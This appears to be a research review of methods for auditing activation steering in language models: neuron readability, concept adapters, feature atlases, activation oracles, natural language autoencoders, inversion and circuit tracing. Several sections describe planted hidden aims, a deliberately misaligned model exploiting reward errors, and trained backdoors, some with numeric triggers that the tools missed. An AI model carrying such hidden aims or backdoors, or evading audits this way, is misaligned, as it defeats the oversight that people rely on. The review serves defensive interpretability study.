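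All of this assumes that a concept lies along a straight line, with more of it in one direction and less in the other, but some concepts seem to follow curves. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes an experiment on a model of a simulated mountain car. Moving the activation in a straight line between two positions passed through regions where the model's output became garbled. Some lines ran into the activation for a third position, and the car jumped there. Goodfire's *can saes capture neural geometry* adds that a single feature direction in an autoencoder gives only a partial view of a curved concept. An instruction to set one such feature to 10 may be easy to read and still produce an activation that the model has never produced on its own.

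### Whether the model's own neurons are readable

Editing the neurons of a feed-forward block avoids the problems caused by the error term and the encoder. Neurons are natural units that the block already contains, the entries in the list of numbers between its two matrix multiplications. The block's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's value times a fixed vector, plus a constant, so setting one neuron to a new value changes the stream by a known amount and leaves no error.

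Researchers moved away from neurons because many looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions nearly at right angles. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is one possible cause of the observed polysemanticity, and that a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these overlapping features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that sparse autoencoders split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into less polysemantic features and revealed curve detectors that earlier work on single neurons had missed.

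Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and in it he reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. He argues that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one language-model neuron began with "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

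For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". According to estimates quoted by the blogger thezvi, about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

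The main doubt about the 70% figure is what counts as one job, since a sample of 500 keeps the sampling error to about four percentage points. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection matters especially for editing. A reader who already knows the story can see why "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together, but someone about to increase that neuron's activation needs to know which of them the model will produce, and "one main job with offshoots" doesn't tell them.

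Other critics doubted that understanding individual neurons would make the whole model understandable. In the Hindustan Times piece, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

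Researchers can measure how many neurons act together. In a companion paper, Curt Tigges and coauthors kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) at each token in the active parts of one Qwen model, and prediction loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. As models grow, each neuron may get easier to label, but an explanation of any one answer gets longer.

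Researchers can also test directly how editing a neuron changes the model's output. The *Neuron Persona Library* records a model's replies to "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 neurons is pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model answered as someone or something other than an AI. This gives a measured effect for every single-neuron edit, though only for one question and one size of push. A catalogue of such effects would be closer to what an auditor needs than a catalogue of what activates each neuron. Comparing the two could show how often Cammarata's labels predict anything about an edit's effect.

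### Models designed around readable concepts

Another approach is to build the model so that it computes its answer from readable units. A concept bottleneck model, an idea from 2020, first computes values for a list of concepts chosen by people, then makes its prediction from those values alone. A model that grades X-rays might compute 0.8 for bone spurs and 0.3 for a narrowed joint. An auditor can change the 0.8 to 0 and see what happens to the grade. However, the designer must list the concepts in advance and label training examples for each, which is hard for open-ended text.

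Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants to extend this principle to large language models. Yang uses "generative interpretability" to mean that a model exposes intermediate checkpoints while it computes an answer, that people can understand these checkpoints without a separate decoding tool, and that later steps depend on their values. For example, a system handling a refund request shows the refund amount at a checkpoint, where a person or program can inspect and correct it before the system acts. Yang argues that a single bottleneck isn't enough because it shows only one point in a calculation with many steps.

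Yang offers no experiments to support the proposal and admits that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write one by hand, never produced one that broad. Yang also rejects the more ambitious goal of making every unit readable, arguing that models need superposition to hold enough concepts. Cammarata disputes that need, and if he is right, limited checkpoints may be too modest a goal.

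A working system published in November 2026 gives some idea of the costs. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach small modules to several layers of an existing transformer:

1. At each chosen layer, a module compresses every token's vector h into a shorter list, z = ReLU(W↓h + b↓), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then expands z into a set of concept values, c = W↑z + b↑.
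2. A gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiplies the concept's value by it, so that a concept can be on for one token and nearly off for the next.
3. A weighted average over the tokens gives one list of concept values per layer.
4. For each possible answer, the final classifier decides how much weight to give each layer, combines the lists and computes a score from them.

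When the layer weights are held fixed, a concept's contribution to an answer's score is the product of the layer's weight, the concept's value and the classifier's weight. For example, a layer weight of 0.5, a concept value of 1.8 and a classifier weight of 2 contribute 1.8 to the score. The path from edit to effect is much simpler than it is for an ordinary steering vector.

The modules learn their concepts from the task, without human labels. Extra terms in the training objective push them to use few concepts and avoid duplicates. Two language models then propose names for the concepts from example phrases, and a third chooses among them. Ranjbar and colleagues treat these names as summaries of evidence, and warn that a plausible name with little evidence behind it can mislead users. The system doesn't meet Yang's definition, because people can't read its concepts without outside help.

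| Task | Measure | Ordinary model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments | Macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 |
| Emotions, starting from a task-trained model | Macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| Toxic comments | F1, main label | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| News topics | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Missing verb | Correct word ranked first | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Missing verb | Correct word in top ten | 86.8% | 80.9% |

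F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that get flagged, and macro-F1 averages it over the labels. The loss in performance is small when there are few possible answers and larger for rare emotions or a whole vocabulary. The missing-verb test, which used a Qwen model, is the closest to what a chatbot does. In that test, about 546 of the 768 concept values were active at once, which is too many to be a useful summary.

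Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the classifier uses the concepts by setting to zero the ten values that most supported an emotion. The emotion's predicted probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 when they removed random values. But the score is close to a sum of contributions, so removing the largest positive ones would lower it in almost any such model. In a control version, trained without the terms that encourage clean concepts, the fall was larger, at 0.371. On news topics, the gap between targeted and random removal was 0.049 for the control and 0.395 for the concept model, so the extra training terms do sometimes make a difference. The test shows that the classifier depends on these values, as Ranjbar and colleagues say, but not what the values mean.

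### Information that slips past the names

A value such as "insult: 0.9" can encode information beyond the concept it names. Suppose training makes it 0.90 for insults that mention a religion and 0.85 for other insults. The classifier can learn to use the difference, and an auditor who sets every insult to 0.90 will unknowingly change how the model treats religion. Researchers call this leakage. It is a risk whenever concept values are continuous numbers and the whole system is trained to produce the right answer, because nothing in that training rewards the model for keeping other useful information out of the values.

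In the toxicity experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned a small set of multipliers for its concept values to make it less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. The multipliers reduced the average change in the toxicity score when one group was swapped for another in a comment from 0.448 to 0.236. Harmless comments that mention a group also became less likely to outrank toxic comments that don't. The multipliers could only have this effect because information about identity had got into the concept values. However, the model became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't, and the score for this fell from 0.970 to 0.951.

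Information can also bypass the concepts. The modules read from the transformer's layers but don't write back to them, so the full hidden vector passes to later layers unchanged. If an auditor zeroes a concept at layer 3, the module at layer 9 can still read the same information from the hidden vector and pass it to the classifier, perhaps under a different name. To remove a concept properly, the auditor has to find it at every layer. A strict bottleneck, which forces everything through the concepts, would prevent this but presumably lower accuracy further.

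### One dictionary for several models

If every model has its own dictionary of features, a label checked in one model can't be reused in another. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose to check features once and reuse them. They run the same text through a panel of models and train one sparse autoencoder on all the models' activations together. The encoder produces a single list of feature amounts for each piece of text, and each model has its own decoder, which turns that list into that model's activations. To add a new model, an auditor freezes the list and fits only a new decoder. Each feature, such as feature 812, then has the same examples and description in every model, though its direction differs from model to model.

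An engineer could use this to give several models nominally the same edit, by adding each model's own direction for feature 812. An auditor could then check whether the edits have the same effect on the models' answers. Shared examples make the same effect more likely but don't guarantee it, for the same reason that input labels are poor guides to output within one model.

The atlas also misses much of the variation in a model's activations. Wu and Che used five open models of seven to nine billion parameters, holding out Mistral from one atlas and Qwen from another. The shared features left 31 to 53% of the variation unexplained for the models used to build each atlas, compared with 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when they were held out. Wu and Che train a second autoencoder on what the atlas can't reconstruct, so that features specific to the new model are listed separately.

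Wu and Che tested the method by training hidden aims into the held-out models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles. The feature for the planted aim ranked first in the second list in all six runs, three for each model. Editing at run time then reduced the planted behaviour to zero, with no change on matched controls. In a comparison on Mistral, neither an ordinary autoencoder nor one trained jointly on a pair of models recovered the aim. The planted aims were clean and artificial, and a real one may well be spread over many features. In unmodified Qwen, the method picked out text about emergency powers and suspending the media during unrest, which is unusual only relative to the four other models on the panel.

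The shared feature amounts come from the panel models alone, so editing the new model's activations at run time can't change them. An auditor who looked only at the shared features would see the same amounts with the edit on or off. The entire added vector would appear in the part of the activations that the atlas doesn't explain.

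## Describing an edit in words

If a steering vector wasn't built from labelled features, an auditor has little to read beyond the author's name for it and the output words the logit lens gives. Since late 2025, researchers have also trained language models to translate such vectors into fuller text.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to inspect. Its input is a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first two question marks holds the place of one vector. After the oracle's second layer, the code rescales each vector v to the length of the activation h at its placeholder and adds it:

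h′ = h + ‖h‖ (v / ‖v‖)

This is itself a steering edit, so the oracle is learning to put its own steering into words.

The oracle is trained on about a million questions with known answers. Some are about a system prompt that the oracle can't see, such as what tone it sets. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or require the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These prediction questions can be made from any text, so nobody has to label them. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end GPU.

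Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also trained models on the tastes of fictional people and asked the oracles about those tastes. Accuracy was about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

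Their test that was closest to a steering vector used the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. One fine-tuned model, for example, had learned to give risky financial advice. An auditing agent read the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had taught. The guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means the agent could name the subject (finance) but didn't notice that anything was wrong with the advice. An older method scored the same but needed about 100 tuning runs.

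Karvonen and colleagues concede that their oracles often guess wrong without indicating low confidence. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that 49.4% of answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. More specific answers were sometimes made up. For example, when asked about a problem that involved arranging plates, the oracle described the letters in "BANANA".

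They also worried about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those. To test for it, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written in response to both complete problems and problems with a missing number. The oracle classified both occurrences of the phrase the same way in 53 of the 54 pairs, although the model's internal state presumably differed. This is a serious weakness for auditing, because an edit changes the activations but not the prompt's words.

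A small test gave a better result. The team steered a model with a "pirate" vector. The steering was so weak that a language model reading the output detected no change, but the oracle still detected a shift. The test used only one vector, so we can't estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions, fed in activations from five layers at once and strengthened the injection. Their oracles still hallucinate frequently, but the answers can be filtered by repeated sampling. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

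They also found that an oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" can contain useful information that its answers leave out. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle mostly answered "No" and was right half the time, but the gap between the two scores ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare these scores with and without the edit. Even then, accuracy on one behaviour may not carry over to another. When *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) changed an oracle's training data, this ranking measure rose from 0.808 to 0.950 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) but fell from 0.829 to 0.763 for sycophancy.

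### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together as a natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions or known answers. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to produce a vector ĥ close to h from the description alone. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², using reinforcement learning for the verbaliser and ordinary regression for the reconstructor.

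The reported measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Suppose the mean activation in the toy model is (1, 1, 1), and the reconstructor produces (3, 1, 1) from a description of (3, 1, 2). The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared distance from the mean is 5, so the fraction for this activation is 0.8. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

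This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Some early runs produced increasingly garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The team prevented this by first training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check for a hidden code, they also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

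The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and this led the team to training examples in which somebody had translated only the prompt into English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the autoencoder on a steered model. They built a vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, scaled it to a tenth of a typical activation's length, and added it at every layer. Adding the vector made the descriptions mention being tested more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them mention this less often. So a description can reveal an edit, at least when the reader knows which concept to look for. An unfamiliar edit may be easier to miss, because the descriptions leave out 20 to 40% of the variation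 in activations and the edit may lie in that part.

The main failure is confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decide which claims to believe by checking for this recurrence and consulting the source text. An auditor who has only a steering vector can do neither, and can only compare several descriptions of the same vector.

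### Activation inversion

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, produce examples instead of descriptions. Their model takes a direction v and writes a short passage x that should make the unedited subject model produce activations pointing along v. To score the passage, they run the subject model on it and take the best match at any token:

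s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

For the friendly vector (1, 1, 0), a passage that produces the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 0.76, and one that produces (4, 3, 0) scores 0.99. The writer trains first on pairs of directions and texts, then by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. This requires no human labeling. Anyone with the subject model can repeat the calculation, so an auditor can check whether a passage matches without relying on the writer.

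De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried the method on 334 vectors made by subtracting mean activations and on 119 vectors trained to produce a behaviour. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts for each vector and picked the vector's concept from ten candidates.

| Texts shown to the judge | Mean-difference vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
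| Summary of favoured output words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Closest matches in web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Texts from an untrained writer | 19.5% | 13.2% |

These are the best results so far for describing steering vectors, but the "correct" answer is the concept whose examples went into the vector. If an engineer's "friendly" prompts also happened to be formal, the judge would still be marked correct for choosing "friendly". The row for the steered model shows that, on mean-difference vectors, the judge identified the concept 10 percentage points less often from the model's own answers than from the inverted texts. So for at least a tenth of these vectors, the judge could identify the concept from the inverted texts but not from the edit's effect on the model's answers. Some of those edits may have been too weak, or strong enough to garble the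 answers.

The examples also tend to resemble each other. When a language model used them to write descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, the descriptions covered only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from web text. The method also worked poorly on features that track position, and failed to activate 29% of those for lists and tables. It named an unstated fact that a model needed for its answer on 50% of prompts, compared with 81.5% for the autoencoder.

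### Scoring a description by its predictions

A description is useful to an auditor if it helps someone predict what the edit will do. We can test this directly:

1. Fix the description before collecting any new answers.
2. Give it to a person or model who hasn't seen the vector, along with new prompts and the unedited answers.
3. Ask for a prediction on each prompt, including whether the answer will change at all.
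4. Apply the edit at its stated strength and score the predictions.
5. Repeat with the author's name for the vector, with a description of some other vector, and with no description.

The last step is necessary because the predictor may do well without the description. For example, if the task is to say which of two answers came from the edited model, the predictor might be right on 80 of 100 prompts when given only the author's name. A description that raises this to 82 adds very little, even if it sounds perceptive.

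The prompts must also be able to reveal unexpected effects, such as the rise in "cloudy" when the toy model's friendly vector also contained formality.

The descriptions also leave out an edit's strength, because all three methods rescale the vector before reading it. The methods would give the same description of 0.5v and 2v, even if only the larger edit changes the model's answer. An auditor therefore has to get the strength from somewhere else.

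Most published evaluations test something easier than whether a description matches the effect of an edit. Karvonen et al. score answers against facts they had trained into a model. Jakkli et al. and Bauer et al. also use known answers where they have them, and otherwise have a language model judge whether an answer is specific and supported. Of these scores, the language model's judgment comes closest to measuring plausibility, and Bauer et al. warn that such judges are noisy.

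Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do make that comparison in two case studies, but they start with the description and derive the edit from it. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences.

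That result might only mean that a description containing "mouse" produces a vector that promotes the word "mouse". In the other case, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd numbers more common, more so than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the setup was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

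De Schamphelaere and colleagues come close to the full test with backdoors. They trained 48 small changes to a model's weights, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another. For example, when "Norway" appears in the prompt, one change writes a direction that makes the model output "rage, hate, destroy". The written direction acts much like a steering vector, and here the correct description is the model's output. For the 32 backdoors with an ordinary trigger word, 85% of the inverted texts contained a word from the output, compared with 21% for the 16 triggered by a numeric code. The team tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. The test also checks only the intended output, not what else the direction changes.

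Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Belinda Li and coauthors, who trained models to explain the effects of activation patching and found that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list predicting the effect of a proposed steering vector as a goal for future systems.

### Whether the edited model can report the edit

If models have some special access to their own activations, an auditor could perhaps ask the edited model whether anyone has changed them. This works poorly without training. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found it unreliable on Claude models, and *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports detection rates between 0 and 8.1% for seven open models.

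They then fine-tuned the models to report edits. They built vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for neutral words from the activation for the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", and added them about two-thirds of the way through the model. The training examples also included unedited runs, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the models detected from 43.3% of edits (Llama 3 8B) to 95.5% (Qwen 2.5 32B). They named the right concept in 29.1 to 78.2% of cases, and none gave a false alarm on unedited runs in the main test. In a separate test that varied the edited token, the false alarm rate was 4 to 6%.

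These rates held only for vectors similar to the ones used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, rescaled them to the same length and compared detection rates.

| How they built the vector | Cosine with the training kind | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
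| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The models learned to recognise a family of directions, and they don't report edits from outside it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa count it as correct when a model doesn't report a random vector, because they want models to detect meaningful concepts, but an auditor would count this as a missed edit.

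Training also changes the model that the auditor wanted to question. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Slightly weakening the fine-tuned change raised the score to 33.2% without losing detection. The ability to detect an edit also did not help models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

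Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got better results by asking a narrower question, without training models to detect edits. They showed a model ten labelled words, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked which position had changed. Earlier work had found that an edit can make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, and asking for a position avoids this problem. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

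| Model | Correct position after an edit | Reports an edit when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

These averages somewhat overstate how well the models did, because the team chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, then kept only the 300 concepts on which that model had done best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on trivial details. When the ten words were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an edit in 87% of unedited runs. Models located random directions less often than they would have by chance.

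Zou and colleagues also found a group of attention heads that influences whether the model reports a change. Resetting those heads to their values from an unedited run suppressed reports while other heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore contain information about an edit and still answer "none", so that answer is very weak evidence that no edit was made.

### Using one opaque model to explain another

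A separate explainer can at least stay the same while the edited model changes. It can also express ideas that no feature dictionary contains and suggest explanations nobody had thought to test, as with the Russian answers. But nobody can trace how it got from the numbers to the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could infer things that aren't in the activation and report them as part of its contents.

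Jakkli and colleagues saw a similar result when they asked an oracle whether Qwen, a Chinese model, was hiding information about Tiananmen Square. The oracle gave good answers, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of their critique, treats this as a separate problem from text inversion, because an oracle is also a capable language model and can answer from its own knowledge. An auditor can check for this problem by asking the same question with no vector and with a random one.

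The explainer may also share the faults of the model it explains, because it usually starts as a copy. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, oracles trained from two models that already had an odd behaviour rarely identified it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results with an autoencoder that started from a deliberately misaligned model. Its descriptions mentioned the model's hidden aim of exploiting known errors in its reward system, and auditing agents used these descriptions to find the cause of the misalignment without seeing the training data. So a shared origin doesn't always hide a fault, but an explainer's failure to mention one is weak evidence that it isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

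I think the objection means that an explanation isn't evidence by itself, but we can still use it to decide what to test. We can rely on an opaque instrument if its readings keep predicting things we can check, and we could come to trust an explainer of edits in the same way. Inversion is a step towards this because anyone can check that its texts match the vector, although a person or another model still has to decide what the texts have in common. Prediction scores are also limited because they cover only the kinds of prompt in the test. If an edit does something harmful only when a rare code appears, a description that makes the edit sound harmless could still predict every ordinary answer correctly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method named none of the numeric trigger codes in their backdoors, even when it had the exact direction that detected them.

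## Tracing an edit through the model

An auditor may know what a steering vector represents, and even predict its effect on most prompts, without knowing which parts of the model use the vector to change the answer. Knowing this matters when an edit fails on some prompts, or when a developer moves it to a new version of the model that may process the vector differently. Researchers identify these parts by running the model with and without the edit, then swapping intermediate results between the two runs.

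### Swapping connections between two runs

Each component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so we can treat the model as a graph with a separate connection from each component to every later one. Researchers can use activation patching on a single connection instead of a whole activation, by replacing the connection's value with its value from the other run and measuring the change in the output.

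The toy feed-forward unit from the first section outputs h₁ + h₂ − 5, or zero if that is negative. Suppose it adds its output to the first number in the stream, and we measure the score of "lovely" minus the score of "cloudy".

| Run | Unit's output | Final vector | "lovely" minus "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | (3, 1, 2) | −1 |
| Add 2v | 3 | (8, 3, 2) | 4 |
| Edit reaches only the unit | 3 | (6, 1, 2) | 2 |
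| Edit reaches only the output | 0 | (5, 3, 2) | 1 |

The edit raises the measure by 5, of which 3 comes through the unit and 2 goes straight to the output.

A circuit is a chosen set of connections, and its faithfulness is the share of the edit's effect that it carries:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the measure when only the connections in circuit C carry edited values, m(M) is the measure when all connections do, and m(∅) is the measure when none do. For the route through the unit, this gives (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

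High faithfulness shows that a circuit is close to sufficient for the effect. Barez and colleagues distinguish sufficiency from necessity, which means that disabling the circuit impairs the behaviour. They warn that strict sufficiency and strict necessity are both hard to establish, because many behaviours use several redundant routes.

### Estimating thousands of swaps at once

Real models have too many connections to patch one at a time. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each swap from a gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the value on a connection changes. It multiplies this rate by the difference between the edited and unedited values.

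The estimate can be badly wrong if the rate changes with the strength of the edit. In the toy model, the unit is off when the strength is 0, so a gradient taken there predicts no effect. At strength 2, the unit's output rises twice as fast as the strength, so the gradient there predicts an effect of 4. The true effect is 3. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced strengths gives an estimate of 2.8.

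*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the same warning about gradients taken at a single strength. Its graph has sparse-autoencoder features as nodes instead of heads and blocks, and keeps only the nodes and connections above a chosen threshold. Such a graph is easier to read, but interpreting it correctly depends on the feature labels being right.

### The circuit behind a refusal vector

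*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces vectors that make a model refuse requests more or less often. It uses the averaged form of attribution patching, with ten strengths, on three open models, each edited at one middle layer.

Cheng and colleagues compared runs with and without the edit on the same prompt and followed them through whole answers. Circuit research usually compares two prompts that differ in a word or two and looks only at the next word. At each position, they gave both runs the same text so far, usually from the edited model's own answer, and compared the scores of the words that the two runs would choose next. They skipped positions where both runs chose the same word, so the circuit describes only those where the edit changed the top choice. In Gemma, these were about 40,000 of 154,000 positions. A measure based on the whole distribution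 of next words gave similar circuits.

| Model | Connections after the edit | Smallest circuit with faithfulness of 0.85 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The effect is concentrated, but nobody could understand the edit by reading a list of 16,100 connections. The connections outside the circuit had a faithfulness near zero, even when the circuit was too small to reach 0.85 by itself, so at least some of the effect must need several connections working together. In the toy model, by contrast, the effects of the two routes add together.

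Cheng and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Gemma and Llama with vectors made in three ways: taking the usual difference between mean activations, training a vector to make desired answers more likely, and training a vector to make the model favor desired answers over undesired ones. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%.

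This gives a concrete reason why different vectors can produce the same behaviour, as we would expect from the argument about non-identifiability. However, the three vectors weren't fully independent. Some of the training answers for the second and third came from a model steered with the first, which may have pushed those two towards the same circuit as the first. Cheng and colleagues also applied all three vectors at the same layer, so we can't tell from this result whether an edit at another layer would use the same connections.

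### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them into the residual stream. Researchers call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

To find out which part matters more to the edit, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for every new word. They saved the attention weights from the unedited run and pasted them into the edited run at every layer, so the edit could no longer change which words any head attended to. They did the same with the values that the heads copy. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to each head's values or from the input to each feed-forward block. This removes the vector's direct effect on that component but leaves any effect that reaches it through earlier components.

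They measured how often the model refused harmless requests with the vector added and harmful requests with it subtracted. The last column shows the average loss after dividing each loss by the size of the original effect in that test.

| What the edit could no longer change | Average loss, percentage points | Range over six tests | Approximate share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads look | 8.83 | 3 to 15 | 10% |
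| What heads copy | 64.00 | 47 to 96 | 72% |
| What heads copy, direct effect only | 47.00 | 17 to 86 | 53% |
| Feed-forward blocks, direct effect only | 45.17 | 23 to 76 | 51% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as fractions of a total. Removing one part can also stop another from working. Each test puts the model in a mixed state it would never reach by itself, and some of the larger losses may come from that mismatch. The mismatch doesn't easily explain the small loss in the first row, since the model kept refusing or complying as before even with mismatched attention weights.

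Part of the reason is arithmetic. Leaving out normalisation, adding one vector at every position adds a fixed vector s to every query q and another fixed vector r to every key k. The match between position i and an earlier position j becomes

(qᵢ + s)·(kⱼ + r) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·r + s·kⱼ + s·r

The terms qᵢ·r and s·r are the same for every j. The softmax turns matches into weights, and adding the same amount to every match doesn't change those weights, so only s·kⱼ can redirect the head. That term could still be large, so the experiment was needed.

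The main gap in this account is the role of the feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, 50 of the 100 most important connections lead into feed-forward blocks, compared with 16 into values and none into queries or keys. Roughly half the effect therefore depends on these blocks, but Cheng and colleagues say they didn't study them in depth, so we don't know what they do with the vector.

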